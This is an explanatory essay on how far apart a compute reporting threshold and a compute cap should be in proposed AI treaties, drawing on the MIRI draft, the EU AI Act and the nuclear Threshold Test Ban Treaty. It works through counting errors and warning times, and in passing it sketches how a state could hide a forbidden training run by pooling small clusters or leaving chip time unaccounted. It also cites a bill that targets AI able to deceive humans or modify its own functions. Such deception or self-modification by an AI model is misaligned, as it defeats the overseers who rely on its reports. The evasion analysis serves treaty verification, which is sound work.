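# How wide the gap between an AI compute reporting threshold and a compute cap should be

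## The reporting threshold, the compute cap and the gap between them

Developers train an AI model by using computer chips to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until the outputs are good enough. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The largest models take more than 10^25 FLOP. Some proposed AI treaties would set two limits on training compute. They would require developers to declare any training run above the lower limit, the reporting threshold (R), to an authority, and would ban runs above the higher limit, the compute cap (K). Runs between the two, in the reporting band, would be legal, but the authority would know about them. No such treaty is in force, and whoever drafts one has to decide how far apart R and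 K should be.

FLOP measures a total amount of computation, like the distance on a car's odometer, while chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second. A training run is any computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, from the first training on a large body of data (pre-training) to later adjustments (post-training, which includes fine-tuning). A narrower definition would let a developer stop just short of a limit and carry on under another name. The most developed two-tier draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until someone can build it safely. The draft's definition of training includes reinforcement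 learning and self-play but excludes prompting, which changes a model's instructions but not its parameters.

### Why drafters count compute

The drafters worry about capability, such as whether a system could take over AI research or help someone build a biological weapon. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they settle for limiting compute because nobody can predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before it exists. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that this uncertainty matters so much because a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists.

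Compute is different, because a developer can work it out before switching anything on:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, meaning the fraction of that peak the chips sustain. The H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip usually used to describe the size of a cluster, peaks at about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic. If 16 H100s each sustain half that speed for 7.3 days, or about 631,000 seconds, the run uses 16 × 631,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5, or about 10^22 FLOP. If they run for two years, the total reaches 10^24 FLOP.

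An outsider can check most of these terms. Chips can be counted because they are physical objects that draw power and come from a handful of factories. The run can be timed, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed. Utilisation is harder to check because it depends on how busy the developer's software keeps the chips.

The weak point is the link between compute and capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between pre-training compute and a model's error in predicting text. But MIRI points out that this error means little on its own, and that the laws assume fixed algorithms and data quality, both of which are improving fast. MIRI says nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, or even an automated AI researcher.

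*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, finds that most treaty drafters use training compute, mainly as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. A filter can be rough because someone examines the models it catches. A cap has no second stage, so setting it too low forbids harmless work and setting it too high permits what the treaty was supposed to prevent.

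In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed drawing the lines by capability instead. They introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they released before introducing the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill also covers systems with "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Neither document gives a figure in FLOP, nor does Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile reading of the bill's wording.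 Based on these accounts, the bill has neither a reporting threshold nor a compute cap.

The complaint in Reason shows an advantage of counting FLOP, which developers can estimate before they train a model. One trait the bill forbids is the capacity to automate AI research, and the sponsors' own press release described today's models as already able to do that. So the bill might outlaw systems now in use, and a developer planning a new one could not be sure it would be legal until after building it.

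### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which they call the Strict Threshold, and a reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which they call the Monitored Threshold. Post-training has a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP, which also applies to any further training of models that predate the agreement. Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, may be kept only at sites that inspectors monitor. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, repeats all four limits, though the agreement would let its technical body revise them.

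A developer can carry out a training run below 10^22 FLOP without permission. Before a run above that threshold starts, the government concerned must send a report to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's international inspectorate, with all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The inspectorate's staff get supervised access to the data and can reject the run if that access is inadequate. Inspectors representing the United States and China must then approve the run in writing while at the facility, and either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, which is part of the draft's wider restrictions on research. During training, the inspectorate can ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, and can order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities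 or behaviour. A government that discovers an undeclared run above the threshold must report it and halt it.

The term "reporting threshold" understates what Scher and colleagues propose for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which is closer to a licensing system in which two governments each hold a veto. A treaty that used their lower number but required only a short notification would be a much lighter policy, and could set the threshold lower still. The inspectorate may also grant exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considers safe, and these can include runs above the 10^24 cap.

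The reasons for the reporting threshold and the cap are quite different. Scher and colleagues set the cap slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They expected models below that level to be safe with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted some margin in case algorithms improved. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of capital ships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already possess.

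MIRI defends the caution by comparing it to braking in fog when you know there is a cliff somewhere ahead. A training run at the cap would cost around a million dollars, which is little by industry standards. MIRI also assumed that an agreement would take one or two years to come into effect, and that by then 10^24 FLOP would produce a more capable model than it did at the time of writing. A year after the draft appeared there is still no agreement, so some of the margin the cap left for this improvement has already been used up.

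The reasons for the reporting threshold are more practical. A run of 10^22 FLOP occupies 16 H100s for about a week, so hobbyists will not cross the threshold by accident. Models of that size have so far seemed harmless. Inspectors could also watch the runs above the threshold to track how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute. The limit on chips follows from the same arithmetic. Someone with the largest cluster allowed outside monitored sites could reach 10^22 FLOP in a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. That delay holds only if nobody secretly runs a bigger cluster, and MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably detect clusters of around 16 chips.

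The post-training cap covers models that already exist. By the middle of 2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to download. No treaty can recall those copies, so Scher and colleagues aim to stop people from modifying them heavily. Because the draft keeps the reporting threshold at 10^22 FLOP for every kind of training, the cap is 100 times the threshold for a new model but only 10 times the threshold for fine-tuning an old one.

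MIRI describes both thresholds as gambles. With the cap, the world would be gambling that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence using methods that predate the agreement. With the reporting threshold, it would be gambling that 10^22 FLOP is too little even with illicit new methods, since no inspector checks the methods used in a run that small. R therefore depends on how large a training run can safely go unmonitored, and K on how large a run is safe under supervision. MIRI argues for each number but gives no separate argument for the factor of 100 between them, which follows from those two judgements.

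### Other schemes with two lines

A cap at 10^24 FLOP goes back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a draft that Akash Wasil co-wrote. It is the usual reference for the idea, though Miotti credits an earlier 2023 proposal for a moratorium on AI development above a set amount of compute. The draft's lower line, the Danger Threshold, is 10^21 FLOP. Developers above it would have to show that they follow suitable safeguards, and the draft suggests information security, risk assessments and outside audits. The band is therefore ten times as wide as MIRI's, and the duties inside it are less specific.

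Scholefield and colleagues also describe the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, a proposal by Tolga Bilge. Only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could develop models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The lower threshold would therefore prohibit private companies from developing models above it.

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these schemes that is law, and its two thresholds are also a factor of 100 apart. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, images or video. Its provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider must then also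 notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

| Scheme | Lower line (FLOP) | Upper line (FLOP) | Upper ÷ lower | Above the upper line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, new models | 10^22 | 10^24 | 100 | Training forbidden |
| Scher and colleagues, post-training | 10^22 | 10^23 | 10 | Training forbidden |
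| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | 10^24 | 1,000 | Training forbidden |
| Bilge | 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 250 | Training forbidden |
| EU AI Act | 10^23 | 10^25 | 100 | More duties, nothing forbidden |

The European figure does not support a gap of 100 in a treaty, because the Act's upper line adds duties and forbids nothing. A provider who accidentally crosses it must notify the Commission and do some extra work, whereas a developer who accidentally crosses a cap has broken the treaty's central rule and may have built something dangerous. The European lines are also much higher. The upper one is ten times MIRI's cap, so MIRI would not allow anyone to train the models that the Act presumes to carry systemic risk, exceptions aside.

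### The gap ratio

The natural measure of the distance between the two limits is the gap ratio, g, which is the cap divided by the reporting threshold:

g = K / R

The gap is better expressed as a ratio, K/R, than as a difference, K − R. The difference is 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP in the MIRI draft and 9.99 × 10^23 in Miotti and Wasil's. These figures are within one per cent of each other, even though Miotti and Wasil's draft starts reporting at a tenth of the compute. The ratios, 100 for the MIRI draft and 1,000 for Miotti and Wasil's, show that tenfold difference.

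The things that affect the gap are proportional too. Counting errors scale with the size of the run. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30%, which is 3 × 10^21 FLOP for a run at MIRI's reporting threshold and 3 × 10^23 FLOP for one at its cap. Better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given capability by some factor each year, whatever the starting point. A cluster running at a steady speed takes g times as long to reach the cap as to reach the reporting threshold, whether it has 16 chips or 16,000.

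Because these effects multiply, it is often easier to think in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A gap ratio of 100 is two orders of magnitude, and 1,000 is three. Using a ratio also cancels the unit. Miotti and Wasil count 32-bit operations and MIRI starts from 16-bit ones, so a limit of 10^24 may not allow quite the same training run in both drafts. Their gap ratios are still comparable, provided each draft counts the same way for its reporting threshold and its cap.

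A gap serves three purposes. It leaves room for error, since a developer would have to undercount a run by more than a factor of g for it to pass the cap without seeming to need declaring. It gives warning, because developers who scale up gradually towards the cap have to declare runs in the band first. It also lets inspectors test the models trained in the band, so they can track progress and judge whether the cap is still in the right place. But with the cap fixed, widening the gap lowers the reporting threshold, so more people have to declare runs that are mostly harmless.

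## How much room counting errors need

The gap has to be wide enough that a developer who honestly miscounts a run at the cap still arrives at a figure above the reporting threshold. The width needed depends on two kinds of error. Developers can misjudge an agreed quantity, such as how busy the chips were. They can also count different things from the inspectors, for instance by leaving out the compute used to generate training data. Misjudgements make some estimates too high and others too low, but a difference in what is counted shifts all of a developer's figures in the same direction, and measuring again does not correct it.

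### Errors in the estimate

The European Union already expects developers to estimate their training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let them use any method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30%. The Commission allows this margin partly because some developers will need a figure before training ends. Developers must also document their assumptions and uncertainties.

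The 30% applies to the reported figure, so the true total may be up to 1.3 times as large. If the cap is 10^24 FLOP, a developer whose run reaches it could honestly report as little as 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. If every estimate met this standard, a gap ratio of 1.3 would be enough to ensure that runs at the cap were reported.

One of the Commission's two methods, the hardware-based approach, is the chip-counting formula, C = N × L × H × U. The Commission gives the example of a language model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time. It puts the chip's peak speed at 989 trillion operations per second, assumes that the chips sustained half of that, and arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If they sustained only 35%, the total was 4.6 × 10^23, and the error from that one assumption takes up almost the whole margin. Looking up the wrong peak speed can cause a larger error, a factor of about two, because an H100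 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

The architecture-based approach starts from the model instead of the chips. For many language models it comes down to a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the words or word fragments the model trains on. For each token, the model first makes a prediction (the forward pass), which takes about two operations per parameter. The training software then works out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass), which takes about four. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token, and needs adjusting for other designs.

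Developers know P and D almost exactly, so this method doesn't require them to guess utilisation. An inspectorate could ask for both estimates. If the estimates differed by a factor of two, someone would have to find out why before the run started.

### Disagreements over what to count

Different counting rules can give totals that differ by much more than 30%. Number precision is one of the smaller sources of difference. Chips can store numbers in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and arithmetic with fewer bits is faster but less precise. The Commission counts every operation equally. Scher and colleagues count either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the raw total, whichever is higher. If the conversion is proportional to the number of bits, which is how their draft measures chip performance, a 32-bit run counts double under their rule. At 16 or 8 bits, the two rules give the same answer.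 Without the "whichever is higher" wording, a developer could halve the official size of a run by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic.

Recomputation is also a modest problem. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again later. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from six operations per parameter to eight, an increase of a third. The Commission lets developers leave this extra work out of their count, but a log of what the chips did would include it. The two approved methods can therefore give totals that differ by a third even when nobody has made a mistake.

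Synthetic data, which is training material produced by another AI model, can make a much bigger difference. The Commission counts the compute used to generate it unless the data is publicly accessible. Discarded samples count too, so a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count all 100. Suppose a model trains entirely on text from a generator of its own size, and the developer keeps one sample in ten. Generation needs only forward passes, which take two operations per parameter for each token. Producing each token the developer keeps therefore takes 20 operations per parameter, and training on it takes 6 more. Counting the generation makes the run 4.3 times as large. If the generator is ten times the size of the model, the factor is 34.

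The definitions in Scher and colleagues' draft contain no rule for counting compute used to generate data. A developer could argue that generating data is not training because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", raises the same problem in a more extreme form. The Commission does not require the developer to count the teacher's training compute towards the student's total. If the teacher took 10^24 FLOP and the student 10^22, the student's total is 10^22 without the teacher and 1.01 × 10^24 with it. Two governments with opposite rules would therefore place the same run at MIRI's reporting threshold and above its cap, respectively.

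| Item | European Commission | Scher and colleagues | Possible effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number precision | Counts all operations equally | 16-bit equivalent or raw total, whichever is higher | 2 times for 32-bit training, none for 16-bit or 8-bit |
| Recomputation | Leaves it out | No rule | Up to about 1.3 times |
| Private synthetic data | Includes it, with discarded samples | No rule | 4.3 or 34 times in the examples above |
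| Teacher model in distillation | Leaves it out | No rule | 101 times in the example above |

It is also unclear whether failed experiments should count. The Commission does not count compute that improves a model only through the lessons people learn from it. Scher and colleagues' definition of a training run includes large-scale hyperparameter searches, in which a developer trains many versions of a model to find the best settings.

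The Commission also measures its two thresholds differently. For the lower one, at 10^23 FLOP, developers count only the compute that directly updates the parameters. For the upper one, at 10^25, they count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data. A model trained on a lot of synthetic data can therefore go from the lower threshold to the upper one with much less than a hundredfold increase in the compute that updates its parameters. A treaty that measured its two limits differently would not have a fixed gap between them, so it should use one definition for both.

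### The chance of missing a run at the cap

It is possible to work out how often scatter alone would hide a run that sits exactly at the cap. An estimate is the product of several quantities, each with its own proportional error, so it makes sense to treat the overall error as a multiplier. The usual choice is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve. An estimate is then as likely to be half the truth or less as it is to be double or more:

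estimate = K × e^ε

Here ε is a random number with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Suppose that 95% of estimates fall within a factor f of the truth. Since 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, σ = ln f / 1.96. The developer fails to report the run if the estimate falls below R, which is K/g. That happens when ε is less than −ln g, and the probability is:

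P(miss) = Φ(−1.96 × ln g / ln f)

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. With f = 2 and g = 2, the formula reduces to Φ(−1.96), or 2.5%. The other cases work the same way:

| Gap ratio (g) | 95% of estimates within a factor of 2 | 95% of estimates within a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 0.0003% | 0.2% |
| 10 | Less than one in a billion | 0.002% |

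Both columns are pessimistic compared with the European standard. If 95% of estimates fell within a factor of 1.3, a gap ratio of just 1.5 would miss about 0.1% of runs at the cap.

The smallest numbers in the table need some scepticism. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress of how well seismologists could measure bomb tests, treats errors in the same way, but cautions that the bell curve is a convenience that roughly fits the middle of the range and almost certainly misdescribes the extremes. The same is surely true of compute. Mistakes such as forgetting to include a second data centre, or entering hours where the formula needs seconds, do not follow a bell curve. Confusing hours with seconds produces an error of a factor of 3,600, which a second estimate by the other method would catch but even Miotti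 and Wasil's gap of 1,000 would not.

Disagreement over rules enters the formula as a constant. If a developer's rules produce totals d times smaller than the inspectors' rules, the estimates centre on K/d instead of K, and g/d takes the place of g:

P(miss) = Φ(−1.96 × ln(g/d) / ln f)

Setting d at 2 would cover either the difference over 32-bit arithmetic or recomputation, the latter with some room to spare. To keep the chance of a miss at 0.1%, the gap ratio has to be about 6 if f is 2 and about 11 if f is 3. If d is 4, which is roughly the effect of leaving out synthetic data in the milder example, the ratio has to be about 12 if f is 2 and about 23 if f is 3.

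So honest error can justify a gap of 3 with clear rules and perhaps 10 with slightly unclear ones. When f is 2, it would justify a gap of 100 only if the two sides differed by a factor of about 33 over what counts. That could happen if the treaty had no rule on synthetic data and developers used very large models to generate it, but adding a sentence to the treaty would fix this more easily than setting a much lower reporting threshold. Even the gap of 10 that Scher and colleagues propose for post-training leaves ample room for error, so their gap of 100 for new models needs some other justification.

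A wide gap also doesn't help with errors close to the cap. A developer might declare a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP and then use 1.1 × 10^24. Inspectors would know about the run because it was in the reporting band, but it would still break the limit. Whether they noticed would depend on how well they could measure the run, and the consequences would depend on how the treaty deals with small breaches. The United States and the Soviet Union had to settle both questions for nuclear tests.

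### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty as a precedent for a numerical cap. The 1974 treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, prohibits underground weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. The United States and the Soviet Union both said in 1976 that they would observe the limit, but the treaty came into force only in December 1990, after they had agreed on a new verification protocol.

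The protocol sets thresholds below its cap that resemble a reporting band. If one side planned a test above 35 kilotons, the other could send inspectors to the site. Above 50 kilotons, it could also measure the yield, either from seismic waves or by the "hydrodynamic" method, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and technicians calculate the yield from the wave's speed. The 150-kiloton cap was 4.3 times the threshold for inspection and 3 times the threshold for measurement.

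These ratios are close to what the formula gives for the measurement errors of the time. American officials usually said that seismologists could estimate Soviet yields to within a factor of two, at 95% confidence. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that newer methods would reduce this factor to about 1.5, and that test explosions of known size would reduce it to 1.3. With an error factor of two, a 150-kiloton test had about a 0.1% chance of being estimated at below 50 kilotons, and about a 0.002% chance of being estimated at below 35.

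The match may be partly luck. The American government claimed that the hydrodynamic method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 only above 50 kilotons, so the limits of the equipment may explain that threshold better than any calculation of missed tests. The thresholds also applied to the planned yield, which the testing side declared in advance, much as a compute treaty begins with a developer's own forecast. If a planned yield rose from below 50 kilotons to above it, and the other side then decided to verify the test, the test normally had to wait another 180 days. A compute treaty could impose a similar delay on a developer who raises an estimate past the reporting threshold, which would discourage convenient underestimates.

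During the ratification debate, some officials treated the factor of two as room to cheat. In 1987 the Defense Department told senators that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, which is the g = 2 case in the table. The chance that two such tests would both be measured that low was about one in 1,600, and for three it was about one in 64,000. Random error is also as likely to raise a reading, which makes a violation easier to detect, as to lower it. These odds are less reassuring for AI, because a state that wanted a forbidden model might need only one run.

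Systematic error caused more trouble than scatter. American seismologists had worked out the relation between seismic waves and yield mainly at their test site in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the waves' energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, stands on cold, solid rock that transmits the waves strongly, so Soviet explosions looked larger than they were. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed overestimates of Soviet yields and incorrect claims of cheating to the failure to allow for this difference. Even with a correction, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could appear to exceed the limit, depending on the method. About as many American tests also appeared to exceed it when seismologists measured them in the same way. If both sides test right up to the limit, some readings will inevitably be above it.

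The rock under Kazakhstan shifted every estimate in one direction, and more measurements of the same kind would not have revealed the mistake. Counting rules can shift compute estimates in the same way. The two countries corrected their estimates by measuring explosions whose size they could establish independently. Similarly, the parties to a compute treaty could each count the same few training runs and compare totals before the limits take effect. This would also remove the systematic part of the error, which a cheat can exploit because, unlike random error, it is predictable. For example, a developer who knows that the inspectors overlook synthetic data can move as much work as possible into generating it.

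### Tolerance clauses

The two governments reached a separate understanding about small breaches, which the Soviet side suggested in the spring of 1974, according to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. Weapon designers could not predict yields exactly, so a bomb meant to stay below 150 kilotons might slightly exceed it. The governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations about them. The United States added that it would review each breach to check that it was not part of a wider attempt to get round the limit.

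The understanding did not define "slight". The Office of Technology Assessment suggested how it might work by comparing the cap to a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Police ignore a radar reading of 58.7, equivalent to 160 kilotons, but issue a ticket above 65. By that standard, a reading of 180 to 190 kilotons would mean a violation had probably happened. That range is 20% to 27% above the cap, close to the European margin for compute estimates.

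A clause like this has an advantage over a wider gap because it deals with errors at the cap without creating extra reports. Increasing the gap ratio from 5 to 10 would not help a developer who overshoots the cap by a tenth, but it would halve the reporting threshold for everyone else.

An accidental breach is less excusable in AI, however. Nobody can stop a nuclear explosion halfway, but a training run lasts for weeks or months, and the developer can keep a running total of the compute used. If a cluster takes 100 days to reach the cap, a 20% overshoot takes 20 more days, during which somebody should have noticed. Honest breaches will mostly be disputes that arise afterwards, such as when an auditor counts recomputation that the developer left out. A tolerance clause for compute could therefore cover only differences in counting, and require developers to stop as soon as their own total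 reaches the cap.

Any tolerance that developers know about also tends to become the real limit. If nobody objects to an excess of 20%, some will plan for 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The Office of Technology Assessment saw the same danger in nuclear testing, where a country could risk one or two tests slightly over the limit and call them accidents. It advised negotiators to choose a threshold at which small breaches would not matter much. For AI, an extra 20% is probably tolerable if the cap already includes a safety margin, but a poor idea if the drafters set the cap at the highest level they thought safe.

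They could also put the allowance below the cap. Developers would have to show that their estimate plus its margin of error stayed within the cap. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a developer with a 30% margin could plan a run of no more than 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. This would keep the cap firm and give developers who wanted to train closer to it a reason to count more accurately.

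## How much warning the gap gives

A gap of 3 to 10 covers honest counting errors, so the main reason for a wider one is to give inspectors more warning. They could get warning in three ways. They might have time to act after a run crosses the reporting threshold and before it reaches the cap. They might see a developer's smaller runs before a larger one. They might also learn from all the models between the threshold and the cap how much capability a given amount of compute produces, and revise the limits accordingly. Widening the gap helps with some of these much more than others.

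### Time within a single run

Suppose a cluster works at a steady speed of S FLOP per second. It reaches the reporting threshold after R/S seconds and the cap after K/S seconds. When it crosses the threshold, the share of the run still to come is:

(K/S − R/S) ÷ (K/S) = 1 − R/K = 1 − 1/g

The speed cancels out, so the share depends only on the gap ratio, g. It is 50% when g is 2, 90% when g is 10 and 99% when g is 100. Raising g from 10 to 100 therefore gives inspectors only a tenth more time, although it lowers the reporting threshold by a factor of ten.

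The number of hours of warning depends on the cluster. The times below follow Scher and colleagues in assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. At 25% utilisation, every time would double. The last column gives their view of how easily governments could find a cluster of each size.

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Finding the cluster |
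|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Difficult |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Becomes difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | Easy |

If inspectors noticed at once that a run on 1,000 chips had crossed a reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP, they would have 11.6 days to stop it before it reached a cap of 10^24. Raising the threshold to 10^23 would leave them 10.5 days. Larger clusters are easier for governments to find, but they leave less time to act. On 100,000 chips, raising the threshold would reduce the warning from 2.8 hours to 2.5.

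Inspectors need longer than that to react. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the agreement's governing council must agree unanimously to call for a visit to a suspected site, and the government then has 24 hours to admit inspectors. A cluster of more than about 11,600 H100s would go from the reporting threshold to the cap in less than 24 hours. If the gap were 10 instead of 100, about 10,500 would be enough. Governments also have five days to clarify a concern that another government raises, and about 2,300 H100s could go from the threshold to the cap in that time.

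The formula also assumes that the training speed stays the same. Even with a gap of 100, a developer could spend a week reaching a threshold of 10^22 FLOP on 16 chips, copy the unfinished model to a data centre with 100,000 chips, and reach the cap less than three hours later. Less than 2% of the run's time would then come after the threshold.

### Declaring a run before it starts

On a large cluster, useful warning has to come before the run begins. If developers must declare a run L days before starting it, inspectors have this much warning before it could reach the cap:

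warning = L + K/S

The gap determines which runs must be declared but does not affect how early the declaration arrives. If the rules required 30 days' notice, inspectors would have at least 30 days to examine a run on 100,000 chips, whether the gap was a factor of 3 or 1,000. Scher and colleagues do not specify a notice period, and they don't need one, because a run above their reporting threshold cannot start until inspectors have approved it in writing.

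It is realistic to require advance notice. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Heim and Koessler (2024) point out that companies already estimate their compute before training, since a large run can use tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required companies to tell the government about planned and current work on models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

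The European Union gives developers up to two weeks to notify the Commission that a model has met, or will meet, its 10^25 threshold. The same deadline, counted from when a run crossed the reporting threshold, would be too slow for a treaty with a cap. Under MIRI's limits, any cluster of more than about 830 H100s could pass the cap before the notice was due.

Some developers will plan a run just below the reporting threshold, find that the model is still improving, and want to continue. A treaty can handle this by making the threshold a stopping point. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, if a government halts an undeclared run above the threshold, the run can resume only with the inspectorate's approval. Developers could also set their software to pause runs automatically at the threshold. If a run pauses there, inspectors have as much time as they want, even if the gap is narrow.

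### Runs that nobody declares

Advance notice does not stop a developer who intends to cheat, and a wide gap helps little, because a hidden run gives off no signal when it crosses the reporting threshold. Such a developer is slowed mainly by the limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites, which would make the run take about two years. MIRI says a run that long would be unprecedented and might be detected. With a limit of 100 chips, the run would take 117 days, and with 1,000, only 12. Moving the reporting threshold would not change these times.

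A cheat might get round a limit on cluster size by pooling several small clusters. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect "distributed training", in which distant sites work on the same model, to become practical for states. They suggest a state might accept a 30% increase in cost to split a run between 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each. The same method would work on a smaller scale against MIRI's limit. Sixty-three sites with 16 chips each would have about 1,000 chips, worth around $30 million, and could together reach the cap in 12 days, or about 15 if distribution slowed them by 30%.

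Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by treating chips that are networked to work together as a single cluster. The rule would make pooling illegal, but somebody would still have to detect the pooling. A data centre with 5,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP by itself in 2.3 days. It draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this power use would reveal it, so they would rather track chips from the factory than search for buildings.

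Someone can also hide a run inside a declared data centre. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and inspectors check whether enough unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden run. On the same assumptions as before, reaching the cap of 10^24 FLOP takes about 281,000 H100-hours. A data centre with 100,000 H100s provides 72 million H100-hours a month. Inspectors would have to account for all but 0.4% of that time to rule out a secret run at the cap, and all but 0.004% to rule out one at the reporting threshold. A lower threshold is therefore harder to enforce in the largest data centres.

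### Learning from smaller runs

Developers have usually worked up to large models in stages. According to Heim and Koessler, the compute used in training has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, a developer at the reporting threshold would take 3.3 years to reach a cap 100 times higher, and 1.7 years to reach one 10 times higher. Inspectors would have time to test several models on the way.

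This kind of warning is most useful when the cap is above anything developers have already trained. MIRI's cap is below the frontier, the largest and most capable models of the day. A company that has already trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP doesn't need to practise at 10^22 and 10^23, so it could propose a run just under the cap on the first day of the treaty. Older models would give inspectors a rough idea of what 10^24 FLOP can produce with existing methods, but less idea of what it could produce with a new one.

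Companies can use scaling laws and a series of small models to estimate quite well how much error a larger model will make in predicting text. It is harder to predict from that error what the model will be able to do. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates imperfectly with error, error with capability, and capability with risk. On a few tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, although on some of these, performance improved again at still larger sizes.

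Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task about 1% of the time. That rises to 12% at 90% per step, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. An inspector who recorded only finished tasks would see almost no successes and then a sharp rise, while one who scored each step would see steady progress. Inspectors should therefore give partial credit when they test models in the band. Heim and Koessler accept that gradual measures like this might help to forecast jumps, but say that choosing the right one is hard. In 2024 they judged capability forecasts to be highly unreliable, partly because forecasters disagreed so much.

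MIRI cites work from 2025 in which scores on standard tests tracked compute closely, but cautions that a test also has to resemble the real task, which is notoriously hard to achieve. It is more hopeful about prediction under a working treaty, because if the ban on research froze algorithms and data quality, trends from small training runs might support solid forecasts.

Post-training can also make a model more capable than regulators would expect from its training compute. Heim and Koessler report estimates that it can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times as much training compute would. A model trained with a tenth of the compute allowed by the cap could therefore match one trained with between half and twice the cap but without post-training. They suggest that regulators could set a threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements in post-training, though they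 doubt that these will let a model skip several generations. In a treaty, this is mainly a reason for a lower cap, since a legal model could later become more capable than the drafters expected.

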